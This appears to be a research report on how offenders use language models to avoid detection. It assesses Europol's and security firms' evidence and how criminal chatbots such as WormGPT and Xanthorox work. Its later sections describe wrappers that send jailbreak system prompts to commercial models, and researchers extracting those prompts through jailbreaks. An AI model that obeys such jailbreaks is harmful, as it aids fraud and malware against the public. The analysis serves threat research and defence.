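# How criminals have used language models to avoid detection, and what that means for AI evaluations

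## What counts as using a language model for concealment, and who can see it?

Some offenders use artificial intelligence to avoid detection, identification or arrest. Most reports of this date from after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. They come from police agencies, AI companies, security firms, academic researchers and courts, and these sources disagree widely about how common it is and whether it works. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it arises because people use the same words for different things and each source sees only part of what offenders do.

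### The tools

A language model is a program that produces text, including computer code, by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Developers train it on an enormous amount of writing. A chatbot, such as ChatGPT, is a product that lets people use a language model by typing messages. The companies that run chatbots train their models to decline certain requests, such as requests for malware, which is software built to damage or take over someone else's computer. Many also watch for abuse and close the accounts responsible. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request its safeguards are meant to block.

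One way to avoid the safeguards altogether is to run an uncensored open-weight model. Some developers publish their models' weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, so anyone can download a copy and run it without a provider watching. An uncensored model is one that someone has altered to refuse little. People make these by fine-tuning existing models (training them further on chosen examples), merging several models into one, or compressing them, according to *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of the uncensored models on public hosting sites. The study found these models in hundreds of malicious applications, though many of those applications, such as erotic role-play services, have nothing to do with concealment.

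A criminal model is a language-model service advertised to offenders, such as WormGPT, whatever model runs underneath. It may be a wrapper, which is a service that passes users' questions to someone else's model under a new name and set of instructions. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) examined 212 criminal services and found eight underlying models, so the number of brand names on sale is a poor guide to the number of different tools. Some of the services ran on uncensored models. Others sent jailbreaks to ordinary commercial models, and the researchers collected 182 of those jailbreaks.

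The tool an offender picks also determines who can see what he asks. If he types a question into ChatGPT, OpenAI can read it. If he uses a wrapper, the company running the model sees requests from the wrapper's account and may not know who wrote them. The wrapper's owner, quite possibly a criminal himself, can read everything. If the offender runs a model on his own computer, the only record is on that computer.

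Offenders know this. *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026), from the research arm of the security vendor Check Point, reports that forum users who want to host their own models repeatedly cite the absence of moderation and account bans, and greater privacy. Few seem to benefit much. One seller of hacking tools concluded that running a model locally was "more of a burden than something productive."

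### Evasion, concealment and four kinds of help

Evasion means avoiding detection while an offence is under way. Concealment means hiding who committed an offence, where they are, what evidence remains or where the money went. Operational security is the habits and precautions offenders use to avoid being identified or traced, such as keeping a separate phone for criminal business. It often fails in mundane ways. OpenAI's threat-intelligence report *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a scam operation, very likely in Cambodia, where some workers gave themselves away in their ChatGPT conversations, for instance by asking for tax advice and stating their occupation as "scammer". A threat-intelligence report is an AI company's or security firm's published account of malicious activity it has observed.

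A language model might help with any of this in four ways:

- Hiding identity and location: a swindler abroad has a chatbot rewrite his messages so that he sounds like a lawyer in New York.
- Getting code past security software: a malware writer asks for a new version of a program that antivirus products already recognise.
- Disguising automated or fraudulent activity: the owner of two hundred fake accounts has a model word every post differently.
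- Hiding evidence and proceeds: an embezzler asks for an innocent-looking invoice to explain a payment.

Concealment is hiding identity, evidence or money, while evasion includes getting code past a scanner and making bots look human to a platform's detection systems. The two overlap somewhat, since a false identity can be useful both during a fraud and after it ends.

Much of what offenders do with chatbots falls outside all four. The same Cambodian operation used ChatGPT for office work, translating between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff and writing daily reports on how much more money each victim might yield. Translation counts as concealment only when its purpose is to stop a victim or an investigator from working out who is writing. A different group in OpenAI's report, which posed as American law firms, comes much closer to that definition because it asked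 for replies in "American English" or in the style of a lawyer. Even there, an outsider has to infer the purpose, because people also translate to be understood.

Criminals often hide their activity without using a language model. Europol, the European Union's police agency, describes at length in its latest annual assessment of internet crime, *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), how offenders route traffic through home internet connections and pass cryptocurrency through services that obscure its trail. A model's marginal help is what it adds beyond what offenders could already get from search engines, forums, accomplices or ready-made tools like these.

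### Five observers

| Observer | What it sees | What it cannot see | Its interest in the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police agencies | Suspects, seized devices and servers, victims' complaints | Offenders nobody has investigated; messages beyond their reach through encryption or deletion | Powers, budgets and access to data |
| AI companies | What users type into the companies' own models, and details of the accounts | Rival models, models on private computers, most of what happens after the chat | Showing that their own safeguards work |
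| Researchers who read underground forums | What offenders ask, sell and tell each other in the open | Invitation-only groups, private messages, people who keep quiet | Publishable findings; sometimes a stated position on AI hype |
| Security firms | Malware samples, attacks on customers, criminals' exposed servers, forum posts | Usually, how the author wrote the malware | Selling protection |
| Courts | Evidence in individual cases, sometimes including chat logs | Everyone whom prosecutors have not charged; facts that neither side needs to prove | Little of their own, but prosecutors and defendants each want a particular reading |

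Europol's core material is criminal intelligence that member states and partner agencies supplied from major investigations it supported in 2025. Its analysts add their own expertise, outside reports and open sources. The material is mostly qualitative, so it is good for describing how a particular network operated but nearly useless for estimating what share of offenders use AI. Europol also argues in the same document for stronger data retention and lawful access to data, which gives it a reason to stress how well criminals hide. This doesn't make its account wrong, but its sources need checking one by one. Its passage on malicious language models, for example, cites Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. When a police report and a security firm's report agree about criminal models, both may rely on the same observation.

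AI companies have the most direct view, since they hold the offender's own words, but those words can be boasts, guesses or lies. In the Cambodian case, the scammers' inputs suggested that they were talking to hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI says it could not verify either figure. *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, a CNA news article of October 2026, describes a political campaign rather than ordinary crime. Its operators asked ChatGPT to find incidents that they could take credit for even if they had played no part in them. A company's threat-intelligence report also covers only the cases that the company caught, and OpenAI notes that offenders may use several companies' models at different stages of their work.

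Forum researchers see a much larger population, but in less detail. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, searched an archive of more than 100 million posts and messages. They identified 97,895 threads that matched AI-related search terms and began between November 2022 and December 2025, analysed 3,203 of them closely, and later added material up to July 2026. They found wide interest in AI and little sign that it had disrupted the technical side of cybercrime. They acknowledge that such an archive misses closed groups, larger criminal operations, and anyone who talks only in private, but argue that a real advance would by now have produced a visible trade in tools and tutorials.

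That argument seems fairly strong for the people who use open forums, but weaker for skilled people with reason to keep quiet, who in Check Point Research's experience leave far fewer traces there. A lack of discussion also may not mean a lack of use. Hughes and colleagues themselves suggest that talk about AI-written articles may have undergone a long decline because the practice had matured and no longer needed discussing. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of fraud discussions on the dark-web forum Dread, has the same problem. It divides fraud into six stages and reports only 8 AI events out of more than 1,000 in the two where offenders carry out the fraud and extract the money. Fraudsters may make little use of AI in those stages, or they may not post about it.

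Security firms usually can't tell who or what wrote a piece of malware by examining it. Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) describes a large, well-made malware framework for Linux whose quality at first suggested a coordinated team. Then the developer left a server directory open to the internet. The files inside indicated that one person had probably built the framework with a commercial AI coding assistant and had a working version in about a week. The firm's analysts called this "a visibility we almost never get." Counts of AI-written malware therefore depend largely on leaks like this one.

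The evidence in that case is good. It consists of internal plans, timestamps, source code that closely matches the plans, and a partial reconstruction by the analysts using the same coding software. Check Point Research went beyond this evidence when it advised defenders to assume AI involvement by default, even with no visible sign of it. No one can check that assumption against a malware sample, and it benefits a company that sells defences. Hughes and colleagues complain more generally that security providers have "clear incentives to present small-scale experimental adoption as a major phenomenon."

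The advantage of court records over most other kinds of evidence is that an opposing party can challenge them. A chat log in a criminal case is also tied to a named person, a date and an alleged offence. But defendants are people the police found, so if a chatbot's advice did keep someone from being found, prosecutors are unlikely ever to obtain the conversation.

### Possible, advertised, observed, effective

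Reports on this subject often slide between four different claims.

A use is possible if somebody, typically a researcher in a laboratory, has shown that a model can do it. Hughes and colleagues consider such demonstrations a poor guide to what criminals do. They compare them to Rowhammer, an attack that corrupts a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing the same parts of it. Rowhammer is real but largely absent from actual cybercrime. Europol's remark that guides to setting up undetectable infrastructure "can be used" to improve a criminal model is also a claim about what offenders could do.

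A use is advertised if someone offers it for sale. In early 2023, a forum user advertised a chatbot for illegal activity, promising that its users would not be traced. Hughes and colleagues reproduce the advertisement in altered wording to protect the poster. It is decent evidence that a seller expected offenders to pay for anonymity, but no evidence that buyers got it. The researchers found very little discussion of whether such services were useful.

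Observed use requires a trace of an actual offender doing it, such as a chat log, a seized laptop or an open directory. VoidLink qualifies, but its files show only that a model wrote most of the malware, not that the malware was harder to detect than a handmade equivalent would have been. It is also a single case, although Check Point Research's headline presented it as evidence that an era had begun.

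Whether the use changed the outcome is the hardest of the four to establish, because it requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Reports occasionally contain something close to such a comparison. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The same user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead anyway, without OpenAI's model. In another influence operation, some posts from a single AI-written batch drew tens of thousands of views and others almost none. OpenAI attributed the difference mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them.

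Both examples concern whether an operation went ahead or found an audience. Showing that a model made offenders harder to catch would require comparing how long similar offenders stayed undetected with and without its help.

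## What have Europol and other police bodies reported?

Police are better placed than most observers to make that comparison because they know how long each investigation took and where it stalled, but Europol has not published such a comparison. In its general assessments of crime in Europe since March 2023, its analysts repeatedly link AI to concealment but rarely cite a case. They describe other ways of hiding at length in the same documents, with names, dates and seizures. Many of those details come from national police forces, whose joint operations Europol supports.

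### The 2023 workshops

Europol's *ChatGPT* (2023) came out four months after the chatbot did. The agency's Innovation Lab had held workshops where Europol specialists, in fields from counterterrorism to information technology, tried out criminal and police uses of ChatGPT, but they did not study offenders.

Europol's experts first tested GPT-3.5, which ran the public version of ChatGPT at the time. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, they retested the criminal uses they had identified. All of them still worked, sometimes with more advanced answers, even though OpenAI had claimed that the new model was less likely to comply with such requests. The public version of the report doesn't give the number of requests, the share that ChatGPT refused or any rating of the answers.

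Europol conceded that everything ChatGPT told its experts was freely available on the internet, but thought the chatbot made that information faster to use. Someone who knows nothing about a type of crime can ask follow-up questions and get specific steps instead of searching for pages and summarising them. This explanation is sensible, but the workshops had no comparison group using a search engine, so nobody knows how much time the chatbot saved or whether its users made fewer mistakes.

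In its conclusion, Europol's report lists "helping criminals to stay anonymous" among the things that ChatGPT could already do, but its chapter on criminal uses, which covers fraud, impersonation and cybercrime, gives no example of this. The closest it comes is a remark that terrorists might use the chatbot to learn about anonymous file sharing. The chapter also discusses phishing, which means tricking people into handing over passwords or money with fake messages. Bad spelling used to give many of these messages away, and ChatGPT can correct it. This makes the fraud harder for victims to spot, but it doesn't hide the fraudster from the police. Europol also produced a longer version for law enforcement only, which may contain better examples.

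The passage on malware has a different weakness, which is that it supports a claim about actual use with evidence of a possible one. Europol wrote that malicious actors had quickly used ChatGPT to create malware, and cited a December 2022 blog post from Check Point Research. By Europol's own description, that post "demonstrated how ChatGPT can be used" to build an attack from start to finish.

Two of the report's questions about the future have stayed more relevant. Europol warned that "dark LLMs", language models hosted on the dark web without safeguards, might become an important criminal business. In the same few months, a forum user advertised a chatbot for illegal activity. Europol also asked whether AI companies would store conversations and whether they should report harmful ones to the police. Storage and reporting matter a lot to an offender who wants to stay hidden, because asking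 a chatbot for advice may leave a record.

In May 2023 Europol sent the report to national delegations at the Council of the European Union, where member states' governments negotiate EU law and policy.

### Two assessments in 2025

Europol's *European Union Serious and Organised Crime Threat Assessment* (2025) has a much broader basis than the workshops. It draws on intelligence from the thousands of investigations the agency supports each year, and on contributions from national police, other EU bodies and companies. The previous edition dates from 2021, so this was the first since ChatGPT's release.

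In the report's opening chapter, Europol states that AI and other technologies are reshaping how crime is "organised, executed, and concealed". It then gives examples of how offenders carry out crimes, by writing messages in several languages, cloning voices, producing malware and generating images of child sexual abuse. It gives no comparable example of concealment. Later in the chapter, Europol states that cybercriminals use AI to automate attacks, manipulate people and bypass security measures. It doesn't name a source for this or say which security measures it means, although getting malware past a scanner is very different from fooling a bank's identity check.

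Europol's *Steal, deal and repeat* (2025), its annual Internet Organised Crime Threat Assessment, came out three months later, in June. The introduction lists the same three uses of AI, but now says criminals "may use" it for them. The evidence probably didn't get weaker between March and June. More likely, two drafters chose different verbs and neither had a particular case in mind. Still, the March document indicates that European police have seen offenders use AI to get past security, while the June one leaves this uncertain.

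*Steal, deal and repeat* makes a firmer claim about deception. One of its key findings is that language models have made social engineering (manipulating people into giving up access or information) more effective, because offenders can tailor messages to each victim and automate part of the work. The report covers only what Europol's European Cybercrime Centre can see, because much of the trade in stolen data takes place in closed channels.

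The same assessment describes a way past security checks that needs no AI. Infostealers are malicious programs that collect passwords and other data from a victim's computer, including details of the device and browser. Criminals can use those details to make their own machine resemble the victim's, so that their login looks like a familiar customer's. Europol supported an operation against the largest of these programs, Lumma, which had infected more than 394,000 Windows computers by Microsoft's count. This mature industry already provides some of the help that AI "may" offer criminals.

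In the March assessment, Europol also mentions AI only briefly when discussing money laundering. It lists "AI-driven automation" alongside cryptocurrencies and decentralised finance (financial services that run on a blockchain without a bank in the middle) as technologies that give launderers more anonymity. It then describes how offenders hide money with cryptocurrency for several paragraphs without mentioning AI again. Its example is ChipMixer, a service that pooled customers' coins to break the trail between sender and recipient. Police took it down in March 2023. Investigators think it may have helped launder 152,000 bitcoins, which Europol valued at roughly EUR 2.73 billion.

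False documents are more clearly a way to hide, but the hard part of forging an identity card is usually the picture and layout, which is work for an image generator more than for a language model. Biometric Update's *Generative AI lowering barrier to digital crime*, an article about the same assessment, reports that smuggling networks get many of their false documents through corrupt officials, but that AI tools can now produce fake IDs quickly and cheaply. That statement is about what the tools can do, and doesn't establish that smuggling networks have used them.

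Other agencies pass on Europol's warnings. *Europol warns of AI-driven crime threats* is a news story about the March assessment on the website of the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center, a US law-enforcement intelligence centre. It opens with Europol's warning that AI-powered scams and payment systems are making gangs "harder to detect". Because the story repeats Europol's warning, it does not show that a second police body reached the same view.

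### AI in the 2026 assessment

The current edition is *The evolving threat landscape*, and its subtitle lists AI with encryption and proxies as things that are expanding cybercrime. Europol published it on 28 April 2026 and covered developments in 2025, according to *IOCTA 2026*, a summary by Riehle (2026) for the legal journal eucrim. Only two of the Europol report's 45 numbered references have AI in the title: the Unit 42 article on malicious language models and a Europol press release about arrests over AI-generated abuse images.

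The most direct statement about concealment is in a short section on automation and AI. Europol writes that fraudsters, communities of child sex offenders and ransomware groups (which lock or steal an organisation's data and demand payment) use generative AI and automated bots as they constantly try to extend what they can do and improve their operational security. Europol gives no source for this. It may well rest on confidential case material, in which case nobody outside the police can check it.

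Europol claims rather little in this sentence. It describes what offenders are trying to do, and they may be failing. It also groups generative AI with bots, and a bot can be a simple script of the kind people wrote long before language models. A fraud network that uses a script to register accounts and a chatbot to write its advertisements would fit the description, even if no AI had advised it on how to avoid detection.

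The table sorts the assessment's main statements about AI. "Observed" means Europol's analysts described something as already happening, whether or not they showed any evidence. "Possible" means they described what offenders could do, and "predicted" means they expect something to happen.

| What Europol states about AI | Kind | Source given | Connection to hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three groups of offenders use generative AI and bots to try to improve their operational security | Observed | None | Direct, but with no method or case |
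| Criminals offer language models on the dark web with the ethical filters removed | Observed | Unit 42 | None stated |
| Guides to setting up undetected infrastructure can make a criminal model's answers better | Possible | None | Direct |
| Fraudsters use AI to impersonate bank staff and police officers | Observed | Police reporting during 2025, with no case named | Hides the caller's identity from the victim |
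| Fraud networks use AI for coding, call scripts and the first screening of victims | Observed | None | None stated |
| Criminals often rely on jailbroken public models | Observed | Unnamed "industry intelligence" | A weakness for the criminals |
| AI tools for assembling code help ransomware operators to change their activities | Observed | None | Indirect, if it helps them to rebrand |
| AI-generated abuse images make it harder to identify offenders | Observed | None for the claim itself | Direct, but through image generators |
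| Criminals have begun to run entire crimes with autonomous AI systems | Observed | None | See the next row |
| Those systems will let offenders keep their distance from their crimes | Predicted | None | Direct |
| Online fraud networks will use AI to manage their infrastructure | Predicted | None | Possible, depending on the infrastructure |

The row about guides is the only place where Europol explains how a language model might help someone set up infrastructure that police can't find. Europol suggests that a criminal could give a model material suited to his purposes, such as malware samples or guides to fraud, and get more precise answers. But someone who has a good guide to staying hidden can already read it. The model would add the ability to ask questions about the guide in his own language and about his own circumstances, which could help a beginner who doesn't understand what he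 is reading. If the guide is out of date, the model may present its errors as fact.

In the fraud chapter, Europol also notes that criminals' adoption of AI "comes with vulnerabilities", because they frequently rely on jailbroken public models. It doesn't specify the vulnerabilities, but one is presumably that the provider may keep a record of the conversation, which investigators could later obtain. If so, asking a commercial chatbot how to avoid the police would weaken a fraudster's operational security.

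The chapter on online fraud begins with a section headed "OFS threat becomes faster and more concealed" (OFS stands for online fraud schemes). Europol attributes the speed to generative AI, which lets criminal networks outside the EU personalise their stories and reach a vast number of people. The concealment comes mainly from telephone hardware, which Europol describes over the next two pages.

In its chapter on ransomware, Europol similarly mentions AI as an aid to assembling code and as a feature groups use to try to attract affiliates, the people who carry out attacks using a group's tools in return for most of the ransom. It doesn't mention AI when it describes how the groups avoid detection. For instance, the newest version of the LockBit ransomware has updated features to hinder forensic examination, but Europol doesn't indicate that a language model was involved in them.

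Europol considers closed ransomware groups, whose members have probably worked together for years, harder to identify. They write their own malware, run much of their own infrastructure and buy few services from other criminals, so police are less likely to find traces of them when they seize a server or an insider leaks a database. These groups rely on trust and on having few suppliers for their security, and renting a criminal language model from a stranger would add a supplier.

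The only case in Europol's assessment that involves both AI and advice on avoiding detection is in the chapter on child sexual exploitation, and the advice came from other offenders rather than from AI. Europol describes a subscription business for AI-generated abuse images with a community of around 1,500 members, who shared tips on using the technology and avoiding detection. Danish police led the investigation, and the administrator was first arrested in Denmark in 2024. Further operations in 2025 identified 273 suspects and led to 25 arrests worldwide.

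AI does seem to hinder the police in this area in another way. Europol reports that the growing volume of synthetic images makes it harder to analyse material and to identify victims and offenders, presumably because analysts first have to work out whether an image shows a real child. Offenders may not intend this effect, and it comes from image generators, so it is poor evidence about whether language models help criminals avoid detection.

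Europol is somewhat inconsistent about autonomous systems, often called AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of actions without a person approving each one. It describes agents as still "a developing driver for crime" in its fraud chapter, but says in its closing chapter that cybercriminals "have already begun" to use agents that can conduct entire criminal workflows with little or no human involvement. Both statements could be true if fraudsters have been slower than other cybercriminals to adopt agents, but Europol describes no case of such use in either chapter. It also predicts that agents will put more distance between offenders and their crimes. That is plausible, although an agent would still need accounts, servers and a way to receive money, and investigators can trace each of those to a person.

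### How offenders hide without AI

The assessment is far more specific about these accounts, servers and payments than it is about AI.

A residential proxy is a device in someone's home that passes on another person's internet traffic, so websites and investigators see the household's IP address instead of that person's. Some people openly sell access to these connections as a way to get around regional restrictions. Criminals rent them or hijack poorly secured home appliances to use as proxies. Europol points out that disrupting a network of hijacked devices may achieve little, because the security flaw usually remains and another criminal can exploit it.

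Criminals have long rented the servers behind the proxies from "bulletproof" hosting companies, which ignore complaints and official takedown requests. One company may lease a server from another, which leases it from a third, each in a different country. Investigators then need a series of cross-border judicial requests, and by the time they get an answer, the records are often incomplete or gone. Some networks now buy and run their own servers instead, so police have no hosting company to serve with a warrant.

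Many online services require a phone number to open an account, which makes it expensive to create fake accounts in bulk. Fraud networks get around this with SIM farms, which are groups of devices called SIM boxes that each hold hundreds of SIM cards. A farm lets a network use thousands of phone numbers that appear to belong to people in the country it is targeting, while its members are elsewhere.

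Authorities in Austria, Estonia, Latvia and Finland broke up one of these farms in October 2025 with support from Europol and Eurojust, the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors. They arrested seven Latvian nationals, who had run at least 1,200 SIM-box devices with 40,000 SIM cards. The phone numbers were registered to people from more than 80 countries. Customers had created over 49 million online accounts, an average of more than 1,200 per card unless the group kept replacing its cards. Criminals used the service for fraud, extortion, migrant smuggling and the distribution of child sexual abuse material, and victims lost millions of euros.

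Europol mentions no AI in the Latvian case. A language model could have been very useful to the farm's customers for varying their posts, since 49 million accounts that all post the same sentence are easy to spot. But it couldn't have supplied the phone numbers. Europol describes people travelling to countries where they can buy SIM cards in bulk with little or no registration, then smuggling them to where the SIM boxes are kept. The operation depends on couriers and hardware, which police can intercept.

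Some fraudsters bypass phone companies by using devices that imitate a mobile phone mast. Nearby phones connect to these devices and receive fraudulent text messages directly from them. Because the messages never cross the legitimate network, the phone company has no record of them to give to the police.

The 2026 assessment describes Cryptomixer, a cryptocurrency mixing service like ChipMixer. It started in 2016, six years before ChatGPT, and mixed over EUR 1.3 billion in Bitcoin for ransomware groups, dark-web markets and others. Swiss and German police shut it down in November 2025 and seized three servers, more than 12 terabytes of data and over EUR 25 million in cryptocurrency. Europol again mentions no role for AI. Mixing relies on ordinary software and a large pool of customers whose coins are hard to tell apart.

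Offenders also convert one cryptocurrency into another, move funds between blockchains, or use coins designed to hide the parties to a transaction. Ransomware groups and the administrators of large dark-web markets prefer to move money across blockchains because it is quick. Some newer mixing services settle transactions automatically, using fixed programs on a blockchain rather than generative AI. Europol puts "automation and AI" under one heading, which makes this difference easy to miss.

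AI may also have little room to make hiding money much more successful. Europol's March 2025 assessment put the share of criminal proceeds that EU authorities confiscate at about 2 percent. Even if a chatbot gave every launderer excellent advice, that figure could hardly fall far enough for anyone to notice. A model might still save launderers time or professional fees, but those savings wouldn't show up in confiscation statistics.

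Offenders can buy most of these methods. The seller of a proxy service or a mixer does the technical work, so a chatbot's explanation of how proxies work would add little for the customer. The exception may be the networks that run their own servers, since they have to configure and maintain everything themselves. A coding assistant could plausibly help them, and Europol expects fraud networks to use AI for managing infrastructure, but it doesn't report that any of the self-hosting networks it describes had such help.

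Europol doesn't mention AI in the Latvian and Cryptomixer cases, but that doesn't prove that the people involved never used it. The case descriptions are only a paragraph or two long, and police may have had no reason to look for chatbot conversations or to mention them. Investigations also lag behind technology. An assessment published in April 2026 covers operations from 2025, often against services that had been running for years, so it would not include any concealment method that became common in 2026.

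On the other hand, Europol had good reason to publish a clear example of a language model helping someone avoid detection. It put AI in the report's subtitle, argued in the report that police need better access to data, and made room for detailed accounts of SIM farms and mixers. Most likely, the investigations it supported in 2025 produced few or no publishable cases in which a language model clearly helped to hide someone. Restricted material may include some, since Europol doesn't publish everything it has and produced a police-only version of its 2023 report.

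## Do WormGPT and its successors deliver what they advertise?

Europol's 2026 assessment notes that criminals offer language models with the ethical filters removed, but it doesn't examine any of them. Security companies and academics have bought and tested several of these services. Most of the services they received answered requests that an ordinary chatbot should refuse. Sellers also tend to promise privacy, and sometimes malware that antivirus programs can't detect, but there is much less evidence that buyers get either.

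### The original WormGPT

WormGPT's developer announced the project in March 2023 on Hack Forums, a large English-language hacking forum, and put it on sale there in June. *WormGPT* (2026), a history of the brand by the threat-intelligence company SOCRadar, dates the launch post to 28 June. Unit 42 puts the launch in July, perhaps because the security firm SlashNext tested the chatbot that month and the press took notice. A subscription cost €100 a month or €550 a year, and a private installation cost €5,000, according to *Hype vs. Reality*, a review of the criminal market by Sancho and Ciancaglini of the security company Trend Micro.

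The developer said that WormGPT ran on GPT-J 6B, an openly published model from 2021 with six billion weights, and that he had trained it further on a large dataset with an emphasis on malware. Sancho and Ciancaglini thought it was most likely the only custom model anyone had mentioned on Hack Forums. They may well be right, but the evidence comes mainly from the developer himself. Lin and colleagues paid for WormGPT but never received access. ITPro's *What is hackbot as a service and are malicious LLMs a risk?* quotes one reviewer who dismissed it as "just an old cheap version of ChatGPT" and complained that it was equally restrictive.

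WormGPT's developer told Krebs on Security (2023), a news site about cybercrime, that anyone who tested the model could see it was no different from other uncensored models or a jailbroken ChatGPT, except that its dataset was big. He had also started to block requests about ransomware and financial crime, so WormGPT would have refused some requests from customers who had paid for an uncensored model.

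He made a bolder claim on the forums in late July 2023, when he told one user that malware from WormGPT would, with 99 percent certainty, go undetected by most antivirus products. He had sold a data-stealing program for months, so he knew something about the subject, but he published no test. SlashNext's well-known trial of WormGPT concerned a phishing email, so it doesn't support his claim about malware.

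The developer, who was advertising his chatbot as "privacy focused" at the time, didn't hide his own identity very well. Krebs linked him to a real name, a city and an Instagram account by searching for a nickname he had used when he first joined Hack Forums.

The best-supported date for WormGPT's closure is 8 August 2023. Sancho and Ciancaglini reproduce the developer's final forum post and report that sales stopped that day. Krebs published his article the same day and describes WormGPT as still on sale, presumably because he wrote it before the announcement. A press account that CISO2CISO republished gives "around Aug. 9", possibly because the reporter noticed the post the next morning, and Unit 42 gives only "mid-2023".

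The developer blamed media exposure for the closure, and Sancho and Ciancaglini mention only that reason. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), a market survey by another security company, also cites pressure from law enforcement but gives no source.

WormGPT was a small business. The developer told Krebs that roughly 200 customers had paid, and Lin and colleagues estimated its revenue at more than $28,000 over two months. If both figures are right, the average customer spent about $140, little more than the price of a one-month subscription.

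### The first imitators

In late July 2023 a Telegram channel advertised four more criminal models: FraudGPT, DarkBARD, DarkBERT and DarkGPT. The channel claimed more than 3,000 successful users. By August it had removed the original offers. Sancho and Ciancaglini found promotional material and demonstration videos, but no proof that any of the four worked. They doubted that the people behind the channel had built four models when WormGPT's team had needed months for one. They suspected that the services passed questions to ChatGPT or Google's Bard through stolen accounts, with a jailbreak attached.

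Lin and colleagues tried to answer such questions by buying the services. They collected 13,353 listings from nine underground marketplaces and forums, covering November 2022 to October 2023, and found 25 advertisements for 14 services. The rest of the 212 criminal tools in their study were publicly available projects. They obtained samples of nine services, two through free trials and seven by paying. They also sent cryptocurrency for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT through websites that were supposed to email access automatically, but received nothing. The seller of DarkBERT became suspicious when they asked what it could do and turned them away.

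Other would-be customers reported the same experience with WormGPT, and some described FraudGPT, DarkBERT and DarkBARD as scams, so buyers of these tools in 2023 ran a considerable risk of being cheated.

Several of the samples were ordinary commercial models under other names. BadGPT and XXXGPT used OpenAI's GPT-3.5, while Evil-GPT and WolfGPT used older OpenAI models. FreedomGPT instead used an uncensored version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. The researchers could read the source code of some services, but for others they had to infer which model was in use from network traffic, which can be difficult. GPT-3.5 appeared in EscapeGPT's traffic, yet *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, a later study with the same lead author, lists EscapeGPT among the services that reportedly ran on GPT-J.

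### What runs underneath

Most of the services that researchers have examined since then are wrappers around existing models. The seller's software adds a system prompt to each question. These standing instructions, which the customer doesn't normally see, tell the model to behave as an unrestricted character.

Simonovich (2025) examined two such services for the security company Cato Networks in *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral*. Sellers calling themselves "xzin0vich" and "keanu" had advertised them on BreachForums, another criminal forum, in October 2024 and February 2025. Both services used the WormGPT name and answered through Telegram. Simonovich asked each for a phishing email and a script to collect passwords, and each provided both. Simonovich then used jailbreaks to extract the system prompts.

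The service from keanu identified its model as Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. A few days after Simonovich extracted the service's system prompt, he found a new one with added instructions against revealing it. The other service's system prompt mentioned Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI, and the chatbot gave technical details that matched Mixtral's design.

A chatbot's description of itself is rather poor evidence of which model it runs on, because models sometimes misidentify themselves and can repeat published facts about other models. The system prompts are better evidence, since a seller has little reason to write instructions about Mixtral for a different model. Even so, Simonovich had no confirmation from xAI or Mistral AI, and neither company responded to The Record's questions for *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from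 Mistral and xAI*.

The best-documented wrapper is Xanthorox, which went on sale on dark-web forums in February 2025. Its developer claimed that it ran custom-built models on his own servers and didn't depend on Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo found in *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox* that Xanthorox's system prompt contained a jailbreak, which a developer who had built his own model wouldn't need because there would be no safeguards to get around. When they asked the chatbot what model it was, it repeatedly named Google's Gemini Pro. They sent their findings to Google, which confirmed that Xanthorox had been accessing its models in violation of its rules.

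Google's confirmation makes this evidence much stronger than Simonovich's, although Xanthorox may also use other companies' models. The researchers then inferred the exact version of Gemini from the chatbot's answers about how much text it could handle, but that conclusion is much less certain.

Unit 42 examined two more services in late 2025. WormGPT 4 is a paid chatbot whose sellers won't say whether they use a jailbroken model. KawaiiGPT is free, and its developer presents it as a custom model. *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, Ciancaglini and Sancho's review of 2025, identifies KawaiiGPT as a wrapper around commercial models.

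| Service | Price | Model underneath | Evidence for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT (2023) | €100 a month | GPT-J 6B | The developer's statements |
| FraudGPT (2023) | About $90 a month | Unknown | None: Lin and colleagues paid and received nothing |
| Evil-GPT (2023) | $10 | An older OpenAI model | Source code |
| WormGPT from keanu (2025) | Not reported | Grok | The chatbot's answers and system prompt |
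| WormGPT from xzin0vich (2024) | Not reported | Mixtral | The chatbot's answers and system prompt |
| Xanthorox (2025) | $300 a month | Gemini, at least in part | The chatbot's answers, and Google's confirmation |
| WormGPT 4 (2025) | $50 a month, or $220 for good | Undisclosed | None |
| KawaiiGPT (2025) | Free | DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi-K2 | Ciancaglini and Sancho, who give no details of how they know |

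Anyone can use the WormGPT name, so buyers can infer almost nothing about a product from it. Ciancaglini and Sancho think it extremely unlikely that any newer version descends from the original. They also describe a website that uses a variant of the name to seek investors for a "next-generation unconstrained LLM". The site claims to have raised over $3 million from 147 investors, but the two researchers have not been able to verify this.

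### Who can identify the buyer?

A wrapper partly hides its buyer from the AI company, because the requests come from the seller's account. A forum user said of Evil-GPT in 2023 that it might be a bargain at $10 if it came with a working jailbreak and access to OpenAI that didn't lead back to the buyer.

But the model provider still receives what the buyer types. A buyer who pastes in a victim's name, a web address he controls or part of his own malware gives the provider a clue to his identity. The provider may also be able to trace requests to the seller through the system prompt, which is likely to be the same for all the seller's customers. Simonovich told The Record that xAI could in theory look for such prompts and cancel the seller's access, though he expected sellers to adapt. This is harder with Mixtral, because a seller can download the model and run it himself.

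The seller has the buyer's Telegram or email account, a record of his payment, and his questions. Xanthorox's developer promises in its terms not to store users' data or share it with anyone. Sancho and colleagues point out that nobody can verify his privacy claims, and he had already given a false account of where his model ran. If police seized a seller's records and obtained the provider's logs, they could match a customer to the text of his requests.

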